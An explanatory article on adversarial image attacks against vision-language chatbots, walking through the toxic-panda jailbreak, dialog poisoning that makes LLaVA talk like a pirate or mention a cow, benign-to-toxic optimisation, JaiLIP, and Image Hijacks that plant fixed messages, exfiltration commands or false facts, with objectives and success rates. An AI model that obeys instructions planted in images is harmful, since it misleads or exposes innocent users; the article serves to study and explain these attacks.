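# Images that make chatbots toxic, change their persona or steer their answers: how serious is the security threat?

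## What does it mean to attack a chatbot with an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Chatbots that describe photographs, explain charts or help with screenshots run on VLMs. Whoever supplies the image controls part of the model's input, and since 2023 security researchers have shown that a suitably altered image can change what the chatbot writes. A chatbot-level attack directly affects only that text, so any damage comes from what people do with it. Attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools such as clicking, sending messages or changing files, can do damage directly.

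Three examples from 2023 illustrate the range of these attacks. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of a panda so that MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, wrote toxic text much more often when the picture accompanied a prompt. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered a picture so that LLaVA, another open model, talked like a pirate in the conversation about it. Another of their pictures made LLaVA keep mentioning a cow while still answering questions about what the picture actually showed.

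Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their examples initial proofs of concept on relatively simple models, and MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA are weak chatbots by current standards. The cases are still a useful introduction to the subject, because the way chatbots turn an image into a reply has changed less than the models themselves.

### From pixels to a reply

The first step turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel. The common kind of image encoder, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), cuts this grid into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch into one long list and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. A transformer, the same kind of neural network that modern language models use, then updates each vector using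 all the others, so that the vector for a patch of black fur also includes information about the animal around it.

Text goes through fewer steps than an image. The system splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token.

Next, the system has to make the image vectors compatible with the language model's word embeddings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a single learned matrix, *W*, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA. The encoder *g* turns an image *X*ᵥ into features *Z*ᵥ = *g*(*X*ᵥ), and *H*ᵥ = *W* · *Z*ᵥ gives vectors of the same length as word embeddings. They first trained only *W*, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, with the encoder and the language model frozen, so *W* learned to produce vectors that the language model could already use.

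The image vectors and the text vectors then go into one sequence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the joined input like this:

$$
y = \theta_{dec}\left(\theta_{emb}(x^{T}) \,\|\, \phi_{enc}(x^{I})\right)
$$

Here *x*ᵀ is the text and *x*ᴵ is the image. The function θ_emb looks up the text embeddings, and φ_enc is the image encoder and the matrix that follows it. The sign ‖ joins the two sequences of vectors end to end. The language model θ_dec takes the whole sequence and produces the reply *y*. The formula leaves out where the image sits among the words, which varies from system to system.

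Last, the language model writes the reply one token at a time. For a reply of *L* tokens,

$$
p(y \mid x^{I}, x^{T}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x^{I}, x^{T}, y_{<i})
$$

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens already written. Every factor in the product depends on the image. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a picture that tilts the opening of a reply tilts the rest as well. In a longer conversation the picture and the earlier replies normally stay in the context, and the influence can carry over into answers to questions that have little to do with the picture.

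Nothing in the joined sequence reliably separates the user's request from what the picture contributed. Both arrive as vectors and change the probability of the next word. This is why researchers compare an altered image to a soft prompt, a numerical input that conditions a language model as an instruction in words would. Engineers ordinarily use soft prompts to adapt a model to a task with little computation. An outsider normally can't insert one, because a chatbot accepts words and not raw vectors. A chatbot that accepts pictures does offer a way in, because its encoder converts pixels into such vectors. Qi and colleagues say they took their method from this parallel.

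Many current models keep the same basic design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with an image encoder, a language model, and a small two-layer network between them that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls this kind of design standard. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

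The formula above is only a first approximation for some models. Qwen3-VL feeds image information into several layers of the language model as well as at the input. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) distinguishes designs that attach a ready-made encoder to a language model from "native" ones that learn images and language together. Some models have no separate image encoder at all; *NeoMME* (2026) lists several, including Gemma 4 Unified, which takes in raw patches. These differences may matter less to an attacker than they seem to. As long as a smooth chain of arithmetic leads from the pixels to the reply, an attacker can calculate how a change in each pixel shifts the probability of each word. Models such as Chameleon break that chain by first converting the picture into codes from a fixed list, so a tiny change to a pixel either switches a code or has no effect.

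### Computed pixels and readable words

An adversarial image is an image whose pixels someone has computed to make a model behave in a chosen way. All three opening cases use such images. The attacker chooses the kind of reply they want, checks how probable the model currently makes it, and calculates how to change each pixel to raise that probability. This set of directions is called the gradient. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in those directions, checks the probability again, and repeats.

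The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker allows to any pixel value:

$$
\| x_{adv} - x \|_{\infty} \le \varepsilon
$$

With ε = 16/255, each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 16 in either direction. The attacker can therefore change every pixel in the image, as long as no single change exceeds that limit. Some attacks have no budget. Qi and colleagues also made images that started from random noise and could take any pixel values, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no bound at all. Results with and without a budget aren't directly comparable, because an image made without one may work very well but look like static, which people would notice.

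Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, and one who lacks them has black-box access. A black-box attacker can send many queries and learn from the answers, or can compute an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. An image that works on a model other than the one it was computed on is said to transfer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds a middle category for attackers who know only part of the model, such as an open-source image encoder inside a commercial product. Of the 65 works it tabulates, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 partial and 9 a mixture. The black-box group includes attacks that put readable text into the picture, so its size doesn't show that computed pixel changes usually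 transfer to closed chatbots.

Such an image carries its message more or less in the open, either as a typed sentence or as a picture of something the user's question leaves unsaid. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried typed text on LLaVA and on PandaGPT, an open model that also accepts sound, and it failed. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure with MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which could not read even black words on a white background. This weakness was specific to the models tested. Jain and colleagues report later work in which text inside an image got harmful requests past a model's safeguards, and other work in which the image placed a request in a realistic harmful scene.

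An image containing readable words works only on a model that can read them, but the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any mathematics. A computed adversarial image can work on a model that reads badly or not at all, but someone has to compute it on a particular model, and it may not work on others. Some attackers write words in a shade so close to the background that people overlook them. That image looks as harmless as an adversarial one, but it belongs with the readable kind because the model still has to read the words.

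Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a classifier that scores toxicity, or another language model, and they may disagree. A success rate for readable images is also very weak evidence about computed ones, and vice versa.

### Two kinds of attacker

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After this pretraining, the model is able to write abuse. Safety tuning is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful text. Qi and colleagues name two common techniques. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example instructions paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human preferences, and training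 pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety tuning trained it to refuse. The term comes from phones, whose owners broke the manufacturer's restrictions on their own devices. Similarly, the attacker in a chatbot jailbreak is the user, who uploads an image to get forbidden text and is the first to read it.

In the other threat model, the user is innocent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for it in *Not what you've signed up for*. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content an innocent user gives to the model. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that applications had begun to feed language models web pages, emails and documents, and that an attacker could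 plant prompts in material the model was likely to retrieve. This material is data, but a sentence in it can work as an instruction to the model. Their account already covered people tricked into pasting the harmful text themselves, and they expected attackers to hide prompts in images once models could accept them.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied the idea to computed images. They noted that even a chatbot with no connection to the outside world is exposed, because the user supplies the image. It could come from a marketing email or be the photograph on a job applicant's CV.

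| | User as attacker | User as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the image? | The user | A third party, through a website, message or document |
| Who asks the question? | The user | An innocent user |
| Who reads the answer? | The user, who may pass it on | The innocent user |
| Who suffers the harm? | Mainly other people, such as those whom the text abuses or misleads | The user, and anyone who relies on the answer |

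The same image can be used to jailbreak a chatbot or to attack another user. If a prankster posts a picture of a panda that makes chatbots toxic, and somebody else asks a chatbot about it, the person who reads the abuse is a victim. But an image that works well for one purpose often works poorly for the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreak images tend to produce text that ignores both the picture and the question. A jailbreaker may not mind, but a victim who asks about a price chart and gets an unrelated rant will notice that something is wrong.

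An attacker who wants to mislead a user therefore has the harder task. Zhang and colleagues call a hidden instruction a meta-instruction if it sets the style or slant of answers while keeping them relevant to the image and question. In one of their examples, LLaVA interprets the same stock chart as good or bad news depending on the hidden instruction. The attacker also has to achieve this without knowing how the user will word the question.

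*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attack image with a delayed effect. The model still handles ordinary requests correctly, such as captioning the picture or naming the landmark, and recommends the attacker's product only when the user asks for advice on a certain topic. The attack still worked when the researchers reworded the questions.

### Why a pirate voice counts

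Developers don't need to forbid pirate talk. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate and thereby overrides the default against swearing. If an image counts as an attack only when the reply contains forbidden text, the pirate image isn't one.

The same document ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then default guidelines. Instructions in images, quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, and the assistant should ignore them unless a higher-ranked source gives them authority. A user can do this, for example by photographing a list of tasks and asking the chatbot to work through it, but a stranger who planted a picture can't. So the pirate voice is fine if the user asked for it but a failure if the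 stranger's picture caused it, even if the replies are identical.

That failure matters mainly as evidence of control. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 refuses a typed request to talk like a character but adopts the voice when given an image perturbed to produce it. A silly voice is much less serious than a dangerous lie, though, and a model may be easier to push into an accent than into a false claim about a medicine. Researchers can only find out how far the control extends by running experiments.

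OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Even a model that obeyed the ranking better might still be vulnerable to computed images, because it must recognise an instruction in a picture in order to ignore it. It could recognise a sentence typed in a photograph, but the pirate image contains no sentence, only pixel values that make pirate talk more probable.

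## How can one image make a chatbot write toxic text?

The altered panda makes abuse more likely in the same way that the pirate picture makes pirate talk more likely. Qi and colleagues collected 66 abusive sentences and computed an image that made MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to write them. When they paired images of this kind with more than a thousand other prompts, the model wrote toxic text much more often, including kinds that did not appear in the 66 sentences.

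### The objective

Of the 66 sentences, 21 attacked one gender, 28 attacked one racial group and 17 attacked humanity in general. The attack looks for the image that gives these sentences the highest probability:

$$
x_{adv} = \underset{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})
$$

Here *x̂* is a candidate image, and 𝓑 is the set of images the attacker allows, for example every image within 16/255 of the original panda. The sentences are *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, with *m* = 66. *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x̂*) is the probability that the model writes all of sentence *i* after receiving the image and no question from a user. "Arg min" means the image that gives the smallest sum.

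A sentence's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A sentence that the model is certain to write has a loss of 0, one with a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of about 2.3, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The sentence then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a loss of about 46. If an image raises the probability of each token to 0.2, the loss falls to about 32 and the sentence becomes about a million times more likely. It's still extremely unlikely, but the attacker doesn't need that exact sentence. An image that makes abusive words this much more likely will probably get the model to write some other abusive sentence.

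Adding up the losses also helps avoid an image that works for only a few sentences. Once a sentence is nearly certain, its loss is close to zero, so any further reduction has to come from the other sentences.

Trying images at random would be hopeless, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. In the version of the method called projected gradient descent, the attacker pulls back any value that has gone over the budget after each small step. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

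Attackers make these images in much the same way that engineers make soft prompts. In prompt tuning, the usual method, an engineer adjusts a few input vectors until the model gives the right answers on a small set of examples. This can work about as well as retraining the model. The attacker adjusts an image instead, using the 66 sentences as examples of the abuse the model should produce. Unlike the engineer, who can choose any vectors, the attacker is limited to those the image encoder can produce from a picture. MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 vectors, which was enough for the attack to work.

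### How small changes add up

It may seem odd that changes this small can have such a large effect. A toy model with no neural network in it shows why they can. Let *s* be a score that decides between an abusive next word and a harmless one, and let it depend on the pixels in the simplest possible way:

$$
s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i
$$

The *x*ᵢ are the *n* = 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Each weight *w*ᵢ is either +0.001 or −0.001, so changing one pixel value barely changes *s*. The constant *b* is the value of *s* when every pixel value is 0. Suppose the probability of the abusive word is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the original picture gives *s* = −7. The probability is then about 0.1%.

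Now the attacker changes every value by ε = 16/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. One such change adds only 0.00006 to the score. But all of them push the same way, so they add up:

$$
\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \frac{16}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 9.4
$$

The score rises from −7 to 2.4, and the probability of the abusive word goes from 0.1% to about 92%.

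Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, typically by about 0.02, because about half of the changes would raise it and half would lower it. The picture would look just as grainy in both cases. The attacker's changes have a larger effect because the attacker uses the gradient to find the sign of every weight.

Real networks aren't linear. The effect of a pixel depends on the values of all the others, so the gradient is accurate only near the current image, and the attacker has to recompute it after every small step. The small effects of many pixel changes still add up, though, and not only in chatbots. According to NVIDIA, researchers discovered in 2014 that pixel changes too small for people to see could control the output of image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. The panda comes from that line of work too, and Communications of the ACM describes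 it as a classic picture that researchers in the field often use.

### The results on MiniGPT-4

In the first of two tests of their images, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 instructions that asked outright for harmful content in four categories: attacks on people's identity, disinformation, violence or crime, and malice towards the human race. They generated ten replies to each instruction, read them all, and counted a reply as a success if it contained the harmful text requested.

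The other test was automatic and used the 1,225 prompts in the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Two classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, each scored the output for six toxic attributes. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one such attribute, averaged over three runs, next to the success rates from the hand-checked test.

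| Image shown to MiniGPT-4 | Any toxic attribute (Perspective) | Any toxic attribute (Detoxify) | Identity attack (by hand) | Disinformation (by hand) | Violence or crime (by hand) | Malice towards humanity (by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda | 34.8% | 29.1% | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered, ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
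| Altered, ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 61.4% | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Altered, no budget | 66.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The highest toxicity rate, 67.2%, came from an image whose pixels could each change by up to a quarter of the full range. The highest rate of identity attacks, 78.5%, came from a different image, with no limit on pixel changes. With the tightest limit, the toxicity rate was 53.6%, still a rise of almost 19 percentage points.

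A larger budget doesn't always raise the rates. Those for violence and for malice towards humanity both peak at 32/255. That may be mostly chance, since the 40 instructions are split among four categories and each has only a few. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/30, which would fit just three instructions with ten replies each.

The top row shows that MiniGPT-4's refusals were unreliable even without the attack. With an ordinary picture of a panda, it wrote the harmful text in about half of the cases where someone asked for disinformation or for violent or criminal content.

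### Why the spread was a surprise

Researchers had already used adversarial inputs to make models produce harmful language, but they chose specific target text in advance, and the models had no safety tuning to overcome. Based on that work, one would expect an image computed from 66 insults to make the model repeat those insults or write very similar ones.

MiniGPT-4 instead answered the instruction. When asked for disinformation, it wrote conspiracy theories and misleading medical advice, although the 66 training sentences contained neither. Its identity attacks also targeted religious minorities, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities, whom those sentences never mentioned. Qi and colleagues call such an image universal because the attacker computes it once and can then use it with any request. They also report a similar effect in an automated test on 1,000 other harmful prompts.

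Their explanation draws on prompt tuning. A soft prompt made from a few examples of a task also works on new cases, and an image made from a few examples of misbehaviour may likewise put the model into a generally misbehaving state. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only what the model wrote, not what happened inside it. A simpler mechanism could explain part of the result. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so an image that makes abusive openings more likely must make other openings, including refusals, less likely. Once a reply has started without a refusal, the model may carry on with whatever the user asked for.

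The effect also varied by type of toxic text. On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective API flagged 2.7% of outputs as identity attacks with the ordinary panda and up to 17.4% with an altered image. Sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%. The biggest proportional increases were in types of text similar to the 66 sentences, such as identity attacks and severe toxicity.

### What the toxicity scores measure

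Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, each score text from 0 to 1 on six attributes. Both cover toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack and threat. Perspective adds profanity and sexually explicit text, and Detoxify adds obscenity and insults. With each tool, Qi and colleagues counted an output as toxic if any of the six scores exceeded 0.5, so a single swear word can count as much as a death threat.

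The classifiers detect offensive language rather than danger, so polite, well-organised instructions for a crime may score close to zero. The scores also depend on the tool, as Perspective flagged more of MiniGPT-4's output than Detoxify did for every image in the table, by about five to eight percentage points. Qi and colleagues concede that the automatic scores may be inaccurate and that hand-checking has no agreed standard, and they present their evaluation only as a proof of concept.

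The starting rate of 34.8% with a harmless panda image comes largely from the prompts. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Detoxify on the prompts themselves and found that 71.4% of those in RealToxicityPrompts were explicitly toxic, meaning that they scored 0.5 or more on at least one attribute. When a language model is given half of an abusive sentence, the most likely continuation is more abuse. The rate also depends on the model. A version of LLaVA built on the more carefully tuned LLaMA-2-Chat started at only 9.2% on the same prompts.

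Kim and colleagues measured how much the wording alone contributes. They gave two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, unaltered images and inserted the beginning of a sentence as though the model had already started its reply that way. They sorted these beginnings into ten groups by toxicity and collected 100 continuations for each group. The least toxic beginnings led to almost no harmful continuations. Even without an attack, the most toxic beginnings led to harmful continuations about 20% of the time, averaged across three automatic judges.

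So the rise from 34.8% to 67.2% mostly shows that the model became more likely to continue foul text. Neither test on MiniGPT-4 covered what most people probably imagine when they hear that an image makes a chatbot toxic, where a person uploads a photograph, asks what animal it shows, and gets insulted. One test used prompts chosen to provoke toxicity and the other used openly harmful instructions. An image that makes abuse more likely without any user question might well cause abuse in an innocent conversation too, but the published percentages don't show how often.

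### An image computed to turn harmless words toxic

Kim and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the objective. The loss for a training sentence is the sum of the losses for its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens given. When the attack evaluates the tenth token of an insult, the model has already been given the first nine. Only the opening of each sentence has to appear without abusive text before it. Kim and colleagues call this toxic continuation and suspect that the resulting images mainly strengthen a tendency that the toxic text would have triggered anyway.

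Their alternative, benign-to-toxic optimisation, separates the words that the model reads from the words that the attacker wants it to write:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{b2t} = \sum_{k} -\log p(t_k^{toxic} \mid \hat{x}, t_{<k}^{benign})
$$

The earlier tokens, *t*ᵇᵉⁿⁱᵍⁿ, come from a harmless phrase, and the target, *t*ᵗᵒˣⁱᶜ, is an unrelated abusive word. Because nothing in the phrase leads towards that word, the image alone has to make the model produce it. Kim and colleagues used this objective in a minority of the optimisation steps and toxic continuation in the rest. They intended the image to make the model break off a harmless sentence, turn to abuse and then continue it.

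They compared three images: an unaltered one, one computed by toxic continuation on the same 66 sentences as in 2023, and their own, with a budget of 32/255. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and four sets of harmful requests. One set, AdvBench, contains malicious instructions in mostly neutral language, and only 1.5% of its prompts are explicitly toxic. They evaluated the replies with Perspective, Detoxify, Llama Guard 3 (a language model that labels text safe or unsafe) and GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

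| Model | Prompts | Judge | Unaltered image | Toxic continuation | Benign-to-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | RealToxicityPrompts | Perspective | 29.4% | 51.6% | 75.0% |
| InstructBLIP | RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-4o | 24.0% | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| InstructBLIP | AdvBench | Perspective | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| InstructBLIP | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RealToxicityPrompts | Perspective | 45.1% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
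| LLaVA-1.5 | RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 53.4% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | AdvBench | Perspective | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |

The LLaVA-1.5 results fit the argument well. The new image does hardly better than the old one on prompts that are already toxic. On neutrally worded requests, the old image has little success, while the new one succeeds three times as often, as judged by GPT-4o.

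The results for InstructBLIP fit less well. By GPT-4o's ratings, the toxic-continuation image raised the success rate on AdvBench from 14.3% to 48.3%, although almost none of those prompts contain toxic language. Such images can evidently do more than continue toxic language already in the prompt, which agrees with what Qi and colleagues found when they read MiniGPT-4's replies by hand. Kim and colleagues have shown that the 2023 objective was poorly suited to requests in neutral language. Their stronger claim, that it doesn't really break safety tuning, holds less well for InstructBLIP than for the other model they tested.

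The same results show that the measured rate of harmful replies depends heavily on the judge, so relying on one judge's figure can mislead. With an unaltered image, InstructBLIP's replies to AdvBench requests were 1.2% toxic according to Perspective, 14.3% successful by GPT-4o's strict count and 62.1% unsafe according to Llama Guard.

When Kim and colleagues gave the new objective more weight on InstructBLIP, the replies became more obscene and less fluent. A toxicity classifier will flag long runs of profanity, but they are of little use to someone who wanted an answer.

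The study's subtitle, *Inducing Harmful Responses from Harmless Prompts*, goes further than its experiments. Kim and colleagues used harmless phrases to compute the image, but they tested it with harmful requests or toxic beginnings. The results make it more plausible that an image could draw abuse out of an innocent exchange, since this one was computed to do so with harmless phrases. However, the study didn't report how often this happens when a user asks an ordinary question.

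### JaiLIP and the headlines of 2026

A close relative of the 2023 attack reached the general press in June 2026. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, kept the aim of making a set of 66 derogatory sentences likely but replaced the fixed pixel budget with a penalty:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{adv,i} - x_i)^2 + c \cdot \mathcal{L}_{model}
$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the altered picture and the original. The second, 𝓛_model, is the model's loss on the harmful sentences, and *c* sets how much weight the attacker gives to making the attack work relative to preserving the picture's appearance. A pixel may now change a lot if that lowers the loss enough, as long as the average difference stays low.

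On BLIP-2, an open VLM from 2023, the share of RealToxicityPrompts outputs with any toxic attribute rose from 33.7% with a clean image to 69.2% with JaiLIP. The older method reached 61.5% to 64.0% in the same experiment, depending on the budget, so the new objective accounts for about 5 points of the 35-point rise. Mia and Amini give no margin of error, and when Qi and colleagues ran the older attack on InstructBLIP, the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 5 points. The improvement on MiniGPT-4 was larger, from 57.1% with the best of the older images to 66.4% with JaiLIP.

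Mia and Amini's own measurements cast doubt on their claim that the changes are imperceptible. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the JaiLIP image scored 0.474, and the older image with a budget of 16/255 scored 0.598. A second measure, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, also put the JaiLIP image further from the original. Nobody asked people whether they could see the difference.

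They also tried the method on traffic offences. They computed images from 130 target responses on transport, put 150 questions to each model, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. The share graded as jailbroken rose from 30% to 75% on BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% on MiniGPT-4. In their sample exchange, the user asks how to roll through stop signs without being caught by cameras. With a clean image, BLIP-2 repeats most of the question rather than refusing. With the altered image, it writes a list of steps, including coming to a complete stop at the sign, which the user wanted to avoid. The attack produced a longer answer, but this example is weak evidence that it overcame a safeguard, because the model didn't refuse with the clean image either.

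The university's press release made this sound more dramatic. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, compared the panda to a "skeleton key" for a company's AI agent and wrote that an altered stoplight had "tricked" the model into explaining how to run the light without a ticket. He didn't mention that the prompt in the paper's example asks for illegal driving advice. He also linked the findings to small models that businesses use for accounting and customer service, but Mia and Amini tested two research models and no agent. His statement that harmful responses nearly doubled is a fair summary of the numbers.

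Other outlets repeated the story within days, some with additions. Digital Trends reported that the method alters nothing visible in the photo, and Slashdot's *How a Seemingly Harmless Image Can Jailbreak Vision-Language AI Models* described the images as normal to human viewers. The Swiss IT Magazine's *Manipulierte Bilder hebeln KI-Schutz aus* repeated the warning to businesses that use chatbots in customer service. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Vdor v jezikovne modele prek slike*, said that the photos contain hidden instructions and that developers had not considered this route until now. But JaiLIP images contain no readable instructions, and Qi and colleagues had published the same route three years earlier.

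The age of the models gets little attention in these accounts. Mia and Amini list their version of BLIP-2 as an "Instruct" model built on Vicuna-13B. That description fits InstructBLIP, one of the three models that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023, and the two studies' rates with a clean image are close, at 33.7% and 34.2%. MiniGPT-4 also runs on Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT's refusals. They didn't use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies were already using for their commercial chatbots in 2023.

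## How can an image change a chatbot's role, topic or slant?

The 66 sentences used to make the toxic panda image shared a tone, which was all the attacker wanted. A role is harder to specify with a list of sentences, because users may ask a chatbot playing a pirate about anything. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this problem with an image that makes the chatbot write an instruction in its first reply and then follow it for the rest of the conversation.

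### An instruction in the chatbot's own reply

They call this dialog poisoning. It works because the model's earlier replies stay in the context, so whatever the model wrote in its first reply is part of the input for its second:

$$
y_1 = w, \qquad y_2 = \theta\left(x_1^{T} \,\|\, x^{I*} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2^{T}\right)
$$

Here *x*₁ᵀ and *x*₂ᵀ are the user's first and second questions, *x*ᴵ* is the altered image, and *w* is the attacker's instruction. The attacker uses gradients, as in the panda attack, to find pixels that make the chatbot likely to give *w* as its first reply, *y*₁.

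In the pirate dialogue, the user gives LLaVA the picture and asks for a description. LLaVA's reply states the instruction to talk like a pirate, worded as though the model had decided on it spontaneously. When the user then asks something else, LLaVA receives the picture, the first question, its own reply and the new question, and it answers in a pirate's voice. Later answers can also be in a pirate's voice as long as the first reply stays in the conversation history.

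The Harry Potter dialogue follows the same steps with a different instruction. LLaVA writes in its first reply that it will talk like Harry Potter, and it does so when the user continues. The attackers changed only part of this image, and the change looks like a processing fault in an unimportant area.

In the third dialogue, the first reply contains an instruction to mention a cow. When the user then asks about the picture, LLaVA answers from what the picture shows and also mentions the cow. The model could therefore still read the picture, even though the altered pixels could easily have made it unreadable.

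Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a sound recording to make PandaGPT mention Italy in its replies. They also made an image that caused the model to write a phishing message. The image attack needs only one turn, because the first reply is already what the attacker wants.

These are all single demonstrations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no success rates and set no limit on how much a pixel could change. They warn that the dialogues may not be fully reproducible, because the models choose words partly at random. The user can also read the instruction in the first reply, so the attack isn't stealthy. Paraphrasing the instruction might make it less obvious, if the model still followed it.

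The researchers had considered avoiding the visible instruction by finding an image whose vectors equal the instruction's word embeddings. This didn't work because image encoders and word embeddings come from separately trained models, and their vectors occupy different regions, a mismatch known as the modality gap. In PandaGPT, space is also limited because the encoder compresses a whole picture into one vector, the size of a single token.

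### Matching a behaviour, or the effect of a prompt

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, ran into the same gap and worked on the model's output instead. Their general method, Behaviour Matching, starts with a rule *B* that gives the desired reply to any text *c* that the user might type:

$$
\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\min} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)
$$

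Here *M*(*x*, *c*) is the model's output for image *x* and text *c*, and 𝓛 measures how far that output is from the desired one. *C* is a large set of ordinary requests, and most of the experiments used 52,000 from a public collection. Unlike the panda objective, which contained no user text, this one adds up the loss over many requests, so the image has to produce the behaviour whatever the user asks.

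The rule *B* can be very simple. In one attack, its output is the same sentence for every request, such as an invitation to visit a website. In another, the output is a command that contains the user's text and would email that text to the attacker if the model were an agent with access to email. For a jailbreak, the output is the start of a compliant answer to each harmful request.

It's much harder to write down a rule for a false belief. Suppose the attacker wants the chatbot to behave as though the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome. Someone would have to work out the right answer to every question that the move might affect. Bailey and colleagues let the model do this itself, with a variant called Prompt Matching:

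$$
B_p(c) = M(I,\; p \,\|\, c)
$$

Here *I* is an ordinary image and *p* is a typed prompt that asserts the false fact. *B*ₚ(*c*) is what the model would output if *p* came before the user's text. The attacker computes an image that has the same effect on the output as *p*, and then no longer needs the prompt.

The image has to match the model's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose the user asks for the capital of the United States. The model answers "Washington" with or without the claim about the tower, but the probability of that answer might differ slightly, say 97% without the claim and 96% with it. The attacker can learn from such differences even when the question has nothing to do with Paris or Rome.

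Bailey and colleagues tested all four attacks on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a language model safety-tuned with human feedback. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on requests they had not used to compute the image.

| Limit on pixel changes | Fixed sentence | User's text copied into a command | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
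| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

A tiny change to the picture was enough to make LLaVA repeat a sentence character for character, but making it reason from a false fact took a much larger one. Bailey and colleagues summarise their results as over 80% success for every type of attack with only small changes to the image, yet the false-fact attack passed 80% only when they set no limit on the size of the change. With a limit of 16/255, it succeeded on 2 of 20 test questions (10%), while the typed prompt succeeded on all 20.

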